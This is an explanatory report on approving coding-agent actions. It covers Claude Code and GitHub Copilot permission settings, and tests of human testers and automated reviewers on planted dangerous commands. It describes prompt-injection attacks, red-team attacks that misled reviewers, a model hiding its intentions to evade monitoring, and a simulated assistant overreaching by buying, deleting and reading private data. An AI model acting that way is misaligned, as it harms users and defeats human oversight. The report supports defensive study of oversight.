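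An ask rule is the closest thing to a required approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that explicit ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, before the action reaches the automated reviewer. The prompt goes to the session's user, so an administrator can require a human to answer it but can't require that human to be someone other than the developer. Mods weaken this requirement. Anthropic's list of changes notes that since 9 November, mods' own tool calls have raised no prompt under a user's ask rules, although deny rules and organisation policy still apply.

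### Sending a live request to someone else

A team that wants the lead to answer prompts in Claude Code has to build the connection, which it can do with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in a session. One kind of hook can allow or refuse an action before it runs, and another can answer a permission prompt. Programs that use Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code, can supply a function that does the same. The billing team could write a hook that posts each production request in the lead's chat and waits for a reply.

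The team would then have to do everything an approval product normally does. The hook has to verify that the reply came from the lead and not from an agent session, and show the lead the exact command instead of the developer's summary. The team also has to keep the agent from editing the hook.

A hook also needs a sensible default for when it fails or nobody replies. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option to Agent SDK hooks that blocks an action, instead of letting it run, if the hook's function fails. Without that option, an action could run without the lead's approval if the approval system crashed. Three days later, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that refuses any action that would wait on a prompt, so the agent can continue with other work.

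When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical directory, such as the developer's home directory, Anthropic's Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the deletion. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder favoured, although two minutes would be too short for a team lead in a meeting.

Without custom work, the team can get a second person's approval only by moving the decision out of the agent's session. The request for the administrator role can go through Microsoft's or Google's access product, and the repaired migration can go through a pull request. The package download has no such route, so the developer or the automated reviewer will have to approve or deny it.

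### Why the requester's approval does not count on GitHub

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task from a developer, works on GitHub's servers and delivers a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve.

On GitHub, people can't approve their own pull requests, but when Copilot writes the code, the developer who asked for it is not formally the author. Without this rule, that developer could be the only reviewer of the change. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* states that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review before merge.

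To enforce this, GitHub traces the agent's work back to a person. It lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the developer as co-author. When a task starts on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes it to whoever created the automation, and that person cannot approve the result either. Google's access product, by contrast, treats an agent's identity as a separate requester. GitHub's approach is closer to the aim of separation of duties, because the developer who wants the migration finished still counts as a requester even though the agent appears under its own name in the log.

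GitHub is less strict about running workflows, the automated jobs that test or deploy code and may have access to passwords and tokens. By default, someone with write access must click an approval button before workflows run on Copilot's changes. GitHub does not exclude the developer who asked for the work, and its instructions for inspecting the changes and approving the run are addressed to that developer. Approving a workflow run is closer to approving an escalation request than merging is, because the agent is waiting and the job may use those credentials immediately. Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to remove the approval step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub acknowledges the risk but says waiting for approval slows down testing.

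### When Copilot's approval counts

In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option, then in public preview, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. Copilot's approval lapses if someone pushes new commits, as a human reviewer's would. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion does not count as an approval.

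A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval option makes no exception for code that Copilot wrote. A repository that requires one approval might therefore accept a change that a Copilot agent wrote and a Copilot reviewer approved. A person would still have to merge it, because the cloud agent cannot merge its own work, but that person could be the developer who requested the change, whose approval GitHub does not count. The change would also not meet SLSA Level 4 unless two people had agreed to it.

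The file-path limit offers a compromise. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests letting Copilot approve documentation and test data while humans keep authority over authentication and payment code. The billing team could exclude its database migrations folder from Copilot's approval. Smith's main concern is accountability, because Copilot doesn't bear the consequences when a change it approved breaks production. That concern matters most for the team lead, whose value as an approver comes partly from having to answer for the outcome. It matters less for a change to a help page, which the team can reverse in a minute.

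### Guidance, and the case for security ownership

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, is stricter than GitHub's new option. It advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner, not to treat an AI's approval as a substitute for human review, and to record which developer approved which change. Teams don't have to follow this advice unless a contract or their own policy requires it.

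For most AI-generated code, OWASP asks for explicit approval from a developer who has read and understood the change, and this could be the developer who ran the agent. It is stricter about files with lasting effects, such as build and deployment settings and the instruction files that an agent reads at the start of each session, including `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. An attacker who alters an instruction file can influence everything the agent does afterwards. OWASP therefore recommends naming specific reviewers for sensitive files, which GitHub supports through a CODEOWNERS file, and requiring a security review when outside contributors change an agent's instructions. GitHub also recommends restricting who can change such files in its governance checklist for large customers.

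This guidance gives security owners a role in approving changes to the controls, but not in answering every request. OpenAI's own practice is similar. Its security team relies on limits set in advance and alerts about unusual activity. An AI system examines the original request, the approvals and the results, and the security team reviews its analysis. While the agent is working, the developer or the automated reviewer answers its requests.

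There are good reasons to divide the work this way. A limit set in advance applies to every session and adds no waiting time, and a developer with a deadline cannot waive it. It also lets one security owner serve many teams, which would be difficult if that person had to read each command. OpenAI sells the controls it recommends, so its endorsement deserves some caution, but these reasons do not depend on its product.

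The main weakness is that a security owner has to write the limits without knowing the task. A rule against all production migrations would have stopped the billing team's repair when its database was already half changed. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean its reviewer lacks information about the organisation's infrastructure. An administrator then has to supply it, for example by naming the storage and services the organisation trusts. That information often comes from the team, so even a security owner who owns the policy needs the team's help to write it well.

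These settings all determine whose approval is valid, but they don't check how carefully the approver reviewed the request. Microsoft's access product would record that a named approver agreed to the administrator role, and GitHub would record that a second reviewer approved the migration, even if each spent only two seconds on the decision. Only tests with known harmful requests can measure how often such approvers would catch them.

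## Controlled tests of developers, pairs of people and automated reviewers

In these controlled tests, researchers plant a request they know is harmful and record whether the approver stops it. AI companies have tested people and automated reviewers this way on coding-agent requests. The experiments on pairs of people come from psychology and economics and use other tasks, such as monitoring a flight simulator, so they apply to a developer and a team lead only by analogy.

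### One dangerous command per session

The 86.4% miss rate in the earlier calculations comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

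The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the automated reviewer both had to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands would still have passed, compared with 116 for the reviewer alone, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers approved 95% of the commands that the reviewer had wrongly allowed, compared with 86.4% of dangerous commands overall, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Adding the automated reviewer to a tester helps much more, cutting the miss rate from 86.4% to 10.4%. These figures assume that neither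 would check less carefully if told that the other was also checking.

The testers also did worse later in sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six. A team lead who receives only a handful of requests a day would be less tired than a developer, but that alone may not make them a good approver.

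Working developers might do better or worse than the testers. They know their own code and would suffer if a command deleted it, so they might notice more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch. The billing agent's request for an administrator role looks far more ordinary than a command that wipes a disk. The gap would remain even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, because they would still miss 59%.

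The comparison also doesn't count refusals of harmless commands, so an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure from this study for such refusals by either the testers or the reviewer. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the results itself, although an outside vendor ran the sessions. Every tester answered requests from their own agent session, so the study measures self-approval, not approval by a lead or a security owner.

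### What automated reviewers miss

OpenAI tested its automated reviewer on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent weakened security, did something irreversible or transferred data the user had not meant to share. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

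That second figure covers only three kinds of attack: running code remotely, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside server. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate falls to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Some of the misses therefore reflect disagreement about how serious an action must be before the reviewer should block it. The lower figure is still more relevant to the billing team, which fears tampered invoices.

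To measure how often the automated reviewer wrongly refuses requests, OpenAI tested it on real requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This is a useful check on how much work the reviewer would hold up, but it assumes the users were right to approve every request. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

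Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Human and automated attackers misled it into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

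Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its automated reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

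A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested both vendors' products in July 2026 at Anthropic's request. It prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each ten times.

| Product and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with the automated reviewer | 0% |
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with the automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access | 19.03% |

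The difference between the two Codex rows suggests that OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. The Claude Code rows provide almost no evidence about Anthropic's reviewer, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the results.

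Across these tests, the automated reviewers missed between 1% and 12% of harmful actions, depending on the kind of harm and how hard somebody tried to deceive them. That is far below the testers' 86.4%, but each company reported on its own product, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

### When people write the rules in advance

A team can decide beforehand what an agent may do instead of judging each request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 scripted actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned task. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently delete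 an old work timesheet and read the user's private messages.

Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, the participant first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

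| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including rule setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through and reported feeling equally in control, so a developer's confidence in a set of rules is weak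 evidence that the rules work.

The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People in the rules group were also more likely than people in the other groups to approve an overreach prompt, and Yan's experiment cannot establish why. Selection could be one reason, since participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain the overall result, because the 40% in the table counts everyone in the group, including those whose "never" rules blocked actions automatically. Participants may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt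 with the risk, but nobody has tested that.

Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, which could have biased the comparison. The gap between the rules group and the people who approved every action was similar, at 25.0 points, in a second analysis that excluded the late recruits, but that analysis included only 16 people from the rules group.

A team that writes rules in advance still leaves the decision open whenever a rule says "ask". If the billing team's policy tells the agent to ask before touching production, a developer who wants the migration finished will decide. The team would do better to decide as many cases as it can when nobody is under pressure. For example, it could forbid the agent to delete backups and allow one exact test command. For the serious requests that remain, it would do better to name an approver other than the developer.

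The participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, because a category such as spending money covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they had not asked for. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. Another difficulty was that participants had to choose rules without knowing what the assistant would try later, as a team writing rules for a new agent would. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the tasks required.

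Rules about categories of actions also need a way to decide which actions belong to each category. In a separate test, Yan prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by name and description, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share wrongly allowed to 11%, but created unnecessary prompts for 7% of harmless tools. A limit set on the cloud role itself avoids this problem because it does not depend on a model recognising the action.

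The middle group's results are relevant to automated reviewers that send difficult cases back to the user. Yan's reviewer identified all seven overreach actions and passed them on, along with three required ones, to the participants running the assistant, who then approved 46% of the overreach. The prompt described the action but gave no warning or recommendation, and explaining why the reviewer had flagged the action might have worked better. Still, if developers routinely overrule the blocks, the high block rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report would overstate the protection in practice.

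These participants weren't developers, spent about 11 minutes on the study and risked no money or data of their own. The same people also wrote the rules and answered the prompts. In a software team, a security owner may write the rules for prompts that a developer has to answer, and the developer might take those prompts more or less seriously than someone who wrote the rules.

### Two people checking the same work

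*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that two-person crews using an automated aid made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid although other information contradicts it. Both result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The finding is evidence against the simplest argument for a second approver, that two people should notice more than one.

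Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and findings. In it, 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The experimenters explained that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. During the session, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and made all the responses. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

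On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either number. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify. Only training that explained the two kinds of error helped, and it only reduced how often people followed wrong instructions. People with that training followed 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 after normal training.

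An experiment of this size could miss a modest benefit from adding a second person. But its conditions resemble the billing team's in some ways. The lead has other work, sees the same screen as the developer and may receive a confident explanation from the agent alongside a list of permissions that contradicts it. Prompting the lead to check carefully might achieve as little as the word "Verify" did.

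An earlier experiment in the same report compared students with and without the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. A team should expect a good coding agent, like other mostly reliable assistants, to improve people's overall performance but make them worse at catching its mistakes.

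Working in sequence, as a developer and a lead would, creates another problem called social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested for it among 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The marks actually came from a script, which marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and then missed five.

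The students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, a miss rate of about 15%. The students working after the robot found 3.30, a miss rate of about 34%. The second checker's miss rate was therefore slightly more than double, compared with the exact doubling that the earlier theoretical example assumed for a developer once a lead also had to approve.

Cymek and colleagues could not detect the lower effort directly. Both groups examined nearly the whole picture, spent the same time on it and said they had worked hard. The researchers infer that the students who worked after the robot looked at the boards less attentively. If so, a record that a lead spent two minutes on a request, long enough to read it, does not prove that they thought about it.

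The second check still helped. In the last part of the task, the robot found 19 of 24 defects and the students found another 3.30 on average, about 22 in total. A student working alone would find about 19. A lead who checks less carefully because the developer has already reviewed a request can therefore still be useful, as long as the lead catches some of what the developer missed and the developer doesn't become less careful too.

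A robot may affect people differently from a colleague, but Cymek and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This effect seems to depend on how accurate the first checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research did not find that people made less effort when their partner was moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor partner.

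Loafing is most likely when a team lead reviews an experienced developer's requests, because the developer is usually right, most requests are harmless, and nobody can easily tell afterwards how much the lead contributed. The team could hide the developer's answer until the lead has decided, or tell the lead that a request came from the agent and that nobody has checked it yet. Neither would help much if the lead assumes that the developer already supports every request that appears for review.

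### Two people who both gain from a yes

The experiments on pairs so far concern mistakes. A second approver is also meant to prevent deliberate wrongdoing, and economists have used bribery games to test whether it does. In these games, participants can gain from a corrupt deal that harms others, at a small risk that the experimenter detects them and takes their earnings.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people to agree before they could pay a bribe. The requirement had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This is mildly encouraging for a team, since a developer and a lead deal with each other every day.

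However, the participants could not talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that two earlier experiments allowed communication and had less favourable results. In Schikora's experiment, pairs of officials deciding together accepted bribes more often than officials deciding alone. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, groups of three in China and Germany were no less corrupt than individuals.

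Horten then tested the effect of communication with 177 participants in groups of three. In each group, one participant played a firm that could offer a bribe, and the other two played officials who both had to accept it. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted 52% of bribes with the chat and 50% without it. But both officials accepted the same bribe 41% of the time when they could chat, and 25% when they could not.

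The 25% is how often two people would both accept if each decided independently and accepted half of the time. With the chat, the officials gave the same answer 79% of the time instead of 50%, so the second signature gave less protection even though neither person had become more willing to accept. The evidence is weak, because this was a student's seminar paper and the participants earned snacks instead of money, but the same effect is plausible in an office. If a developer messages the lead to explain why the agent needs the administrator role before sending the request, the two approvals are no longer separate judgements.

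The lead has to talk to someone to learn about the task. The team could have the lead read the agent's exact request and the list of permissions before hearing the developer's explanation.

Bribery also differs from most escalation requests because the participants knew the deal was harmful, while a developer who approves the administrator role usually believes it is safe. The games are more informative about shared interests, because both members of each pair profited from agreeing to the deal, much as a developer and a lead both benefit when the migration is finished on time. None of these experiments added an approver who gained nothing from the deal, which is supposed to be the security owner's position.

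### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments had a team lead or a security owner judge the same coding-agent requests as the developer who ran the agent. Anthropic's testers answered requests from their own sessions, and Yan's participants supervised their own simulated assistants. The pairs on the flight simulator and in the bribery games had equal knowledge of the task. The experiments therefore did not test the differences in knowledge and independence that are supposed to distinguish the three approvers.

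There is therefore no measured value for the most important quantity in the earlier cost calculation, the share of harmful requests that a lead or security owner would approve after the developer missed them. The experiments on pairs suggest that this share would be higher than the same person's miss rate when working alone, though a security owner's training could lower it. The sizes of both effects are unknown for coding-agent requests.

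An experiment could settle this by planting harmful requests in real work and sending every request the developer approves to both a lead and a security owner, who would each decide independently. It would also need to record how often reviewers refuse legitimate requests and how long requests wait.

Such a test would be expensive. Distinguishing a group of approvers that misses 70% of harmful requests from one that misses 50% takes about 93 harmful requests per group, at the usual statistical standards. If developers let through 86.4% of harmful requests, the researchers would have to plant about 108 to get 93 past them. With one planted request per person, as in Anthropic's study, the test would need 93 team leads and 93 security owners. Planting several per person would require fewer people, but they might start to expect the requests and read more carefully than usual.

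## Field studies of approval by managers, second checkers and outside boards

Companies and hospitals have required second approvals for decades, and researchers have studied how people give them in ordinary work. Managers confirm their staff's access to company systems, nurses check each other's doses, and boards approve changes to banking software. None of these people was answering a coding agent, but they were doing their own jobs, with colleagues waiting and real consequences for mistakes, conditions that most of the experiments lacked.

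### Managers who confirm their staff's access

In an access review, a manager or an application's administrator goes through a list of users' permissions and marks each one to keep or remove. Auditors often require these reviews because permissions tend to outlast the work that justified them. A lead deciding on the billing agent's administrator role makes a similar judgment about whether the work justifies the permission.

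In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) used interviews to identify five difficulties with access reviews: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the employee's job and access rights, and the history of the policy. Managers often lack some of this knowledge. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) add that permissions may have uninformative names, and that managers do not see the reviews as their real responsibility. Some organisations hold reviews quarterly when the rules require only one a year, in case too few managers take part.

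*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) reports the results of one quarterly review of permissions at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

A low removal rate could simply mean that most of the permissions were correct. Judging it requires knowing how many were excessive, and the only available figure is rough. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists how much of the access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. If that held at Groll's company, the reviewers removed at most one in 18 excessive permissions and missed at least 94%. The true miss rate may be much lower, because earlier quarterly reviews may already have removed many excessive permissions. Two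 of the four researchers who collected the estimate also work for a company that sells access-review software.

Groll says reviewers keep permissions they should remove partly because they have too many decisions to make, and a manager may not understand what a permission allows. Removing one can also stop somebody's work, so approving is easier. A lead who receives a request for a cloud role is in much the same position, because a refusal blocks the agent immediately, while the harm from an approval may never happen.

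The company's data show what the reviewers decided but not how, so nobody can count the permissions they approved without checking. Groll and his colleagues instead looked for suspicious approvals. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on each permission that reviewer had kept. At first the models approved almost everything, as the reviewers had. The researchers then gave more weight to models trained on similar cases and flagged any approval with less than 60% of the weighted vote.

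This method flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals for one large application, and experts from the two companies involved confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. They attributed some to haste or to a reviewer pressing the wrong button. The result shows that an audit can find bad approvals with little manual review, but the experts examined only the flagged approvals, so it is unknown how many bad ones the method missed. The method also needs a large organisation. A billing team with eight developers would not produce enough decisions to train a separate model for each approver.

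### Better information and better screens

Reviewers can do much better than that company's figures suggest. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a page describing the work of three marketing teams and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The page contained enough information to decide every case correctly. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. Their average results imply they kept roughly 24% of the excessive permissions and removed about 11% of the legitimate ones.

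That miss rate is far lower than the 86.4% among Anthropic's testers, but the students had an easier task. They had a clear description of who needed what, and no colleague would complain if they removed something. Half the permissions were wrong, which gave them a reason to keep looking. A team lead who sees one harmful request in 1,000 has far less reason to expect another.

The study also tested whether a preselected answer changes people's decisions. With "reject" preselected, students kept 51.8% of the permissions, compared with 57.8% when nothing was preselected. But a slightly larger share of the permissions they kept was excessive (22.9%, compared with 21.0%), and they also removed more legitimate ones. Preselecting "accept" cut the time taken by about a quarter and hardly affected the errors. With 34 people in each group, the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

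Jaferian and colleagues found something similar when they tested a new review screen on 340 participants. Compared with two commercial products, it made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. A clearer prompt might therefore save a team lead time without improving the decision much. Requiring approvers to give a reason may not help either. A manager at an insurance company told Baumer and colleagues that the firm had once required a note for each permission, and that one reviewer had typed question marks in every box.

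Access reviews differ from most escalation requests because they cover many old permissions at once and nobody is waiting for an answer. Their results apply best to standing rules and cloud roles, which also accumulate. Groll's figures suggest that a quarterly review by the team lead would leave nearly all standing rules in place, so if developers can save these rules freely, an automatic expiry date would be safer.

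### Nurses who check each other's doses

Double-checking medicines resembles approving an agent's live request, in that two nurses must agree on a specific dose shortly before one of them gives it, and neither can take the dose back afterward. The second nurse usually has the same training as the first, so the check is more like approval by a peer than review by a security owner.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in an Australian children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

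Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a complete check for 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1.0% of the doses, were independent. For 92.5% of the doses, the check was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. A lead who reads the developer's explanation before the agent's request is also making a primed check.

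| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double-check | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| Odds of an error, relative to no double-check | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Odds of a more severe error, relative to no double-check | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

A ratio below 1 favours the double-check, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval. For the required checks, both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with no benefit, but also with a 35% reduction in the odds of an error.

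The optional checks were associated with fewer and less severe errors. Nurses may have paid more attention when they had chosen to ask for help. Alternatively, careful nurses, or nurses on a quiet shift, may have asked more often and would have made fewer errors anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but their study was observational, so they could not rule out the second explanation. If the first is right, a team should make it easy for developers to request a second opinion when they are unsure, even on requests that don't require one.

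To use these results in the earlier cost calculation, we can treat each ratio as the share of remaining errors that the second person missed. This overstates how much the second person helps, because odds ratios exaggerate a benefit when errors are common. If the harm is $100,000 and a review costs about $20 per request, a second approver as effective as the optional checks would save about $25, slightly more than the review costs. One as effective as the required checks would save less than $10.

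### Why the second check becomes a signature

Research from other hospitals suggests that these results are not unique to one hospital. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Nurses made the required check for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so readers cannot tell which kind most of the studies measured.

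*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes a hospital that required two nurses to sign for each medicine. Primed checking developed as a practical way to obtain the signatures, and the researchers called the process "performative at best". Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues for independent checks, and many thought them unnecessary for familiar patients and medicines. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole procedure for a dose that had been right on the previous three shifts.

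Approvers of agent requests could easily reason the same way. A lead who has approved the first nine Python scripts of the migration may check the tenth only for the word `python`. Unlike a repeated dose, each script can contain something different, so the lead can infer little about the next one from the earlier approvals.

Nurses also skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the risk is low, according to the later review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*. A completed record does not prove that the second nurse checked independently or paid attention, according to the review.

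One remedy would be to reserve second checks for the most dangerous cases, but there is little evidence on this. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, 43% of units had a second doctor verify only prescriptions for high-risk drugs, and this share did not differ significantly between units that reported more errors and those that reported fewer. Of the units that reported fewer errors, 25% verified every prescription, compared with 15% of the others, but verifying none was about equally common in both groups. The survey cannot show which policy is safer, because better-staffed units may both check more and make fewer mistakes.

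### Boards outside the team

A change advisory board reviews proposed changes to software or other technology before they go live. Its members usually come from outside the team that wrote the change, so it is the closest of these examples to a security owner. But it reviews planned releases rather than individual commands from an agent that has stopped partway through a task.

The best-known evidence against outside approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared organisations on speed and reliability. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that external approval correlated with slower delivery of changes, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. External approval did not correlate with the change fail rate,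 the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar results from the 2019 *State of DevOps Report*. DORA found no evidence that more formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that heavy approval could cause more failures, because slow approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are more likely to break something.

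Something similar could happen with agents' permissions. If every request to a security owner takes half a day, a developer has good reason to ask once for an administrator role instead of making five requests for narrower ones. The security owner would then see fewer requests, each for broader access.

DORA recommends peer review within the team, supported by automated tests, and argues that this also satisfies rules on separation of duties. It still gives boards a role in coordinating teams and deciding trade-offs between speed and business risk, and it advises organisations to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. The research therefore counts against sending every change to an outside body, but it does not show that a security owner should never review a request for an administrator role.

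Another important weakness is that the findings are correlations from surveys in which people describe their own organisations. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after problems in production. Boards would then be most common on fragile systems, which fail more often with or without a board. If boards prevented some of those failures, they could bring their failure rate down to the average, and a survey would show no correlation even though the boards had helped. This objection applies less to the finding on speed, because waiting for approval is part of the time a change takes.

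### What a year of bank changes shows

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. According to its report, *Implementing technology change*, change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Nevertheless, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

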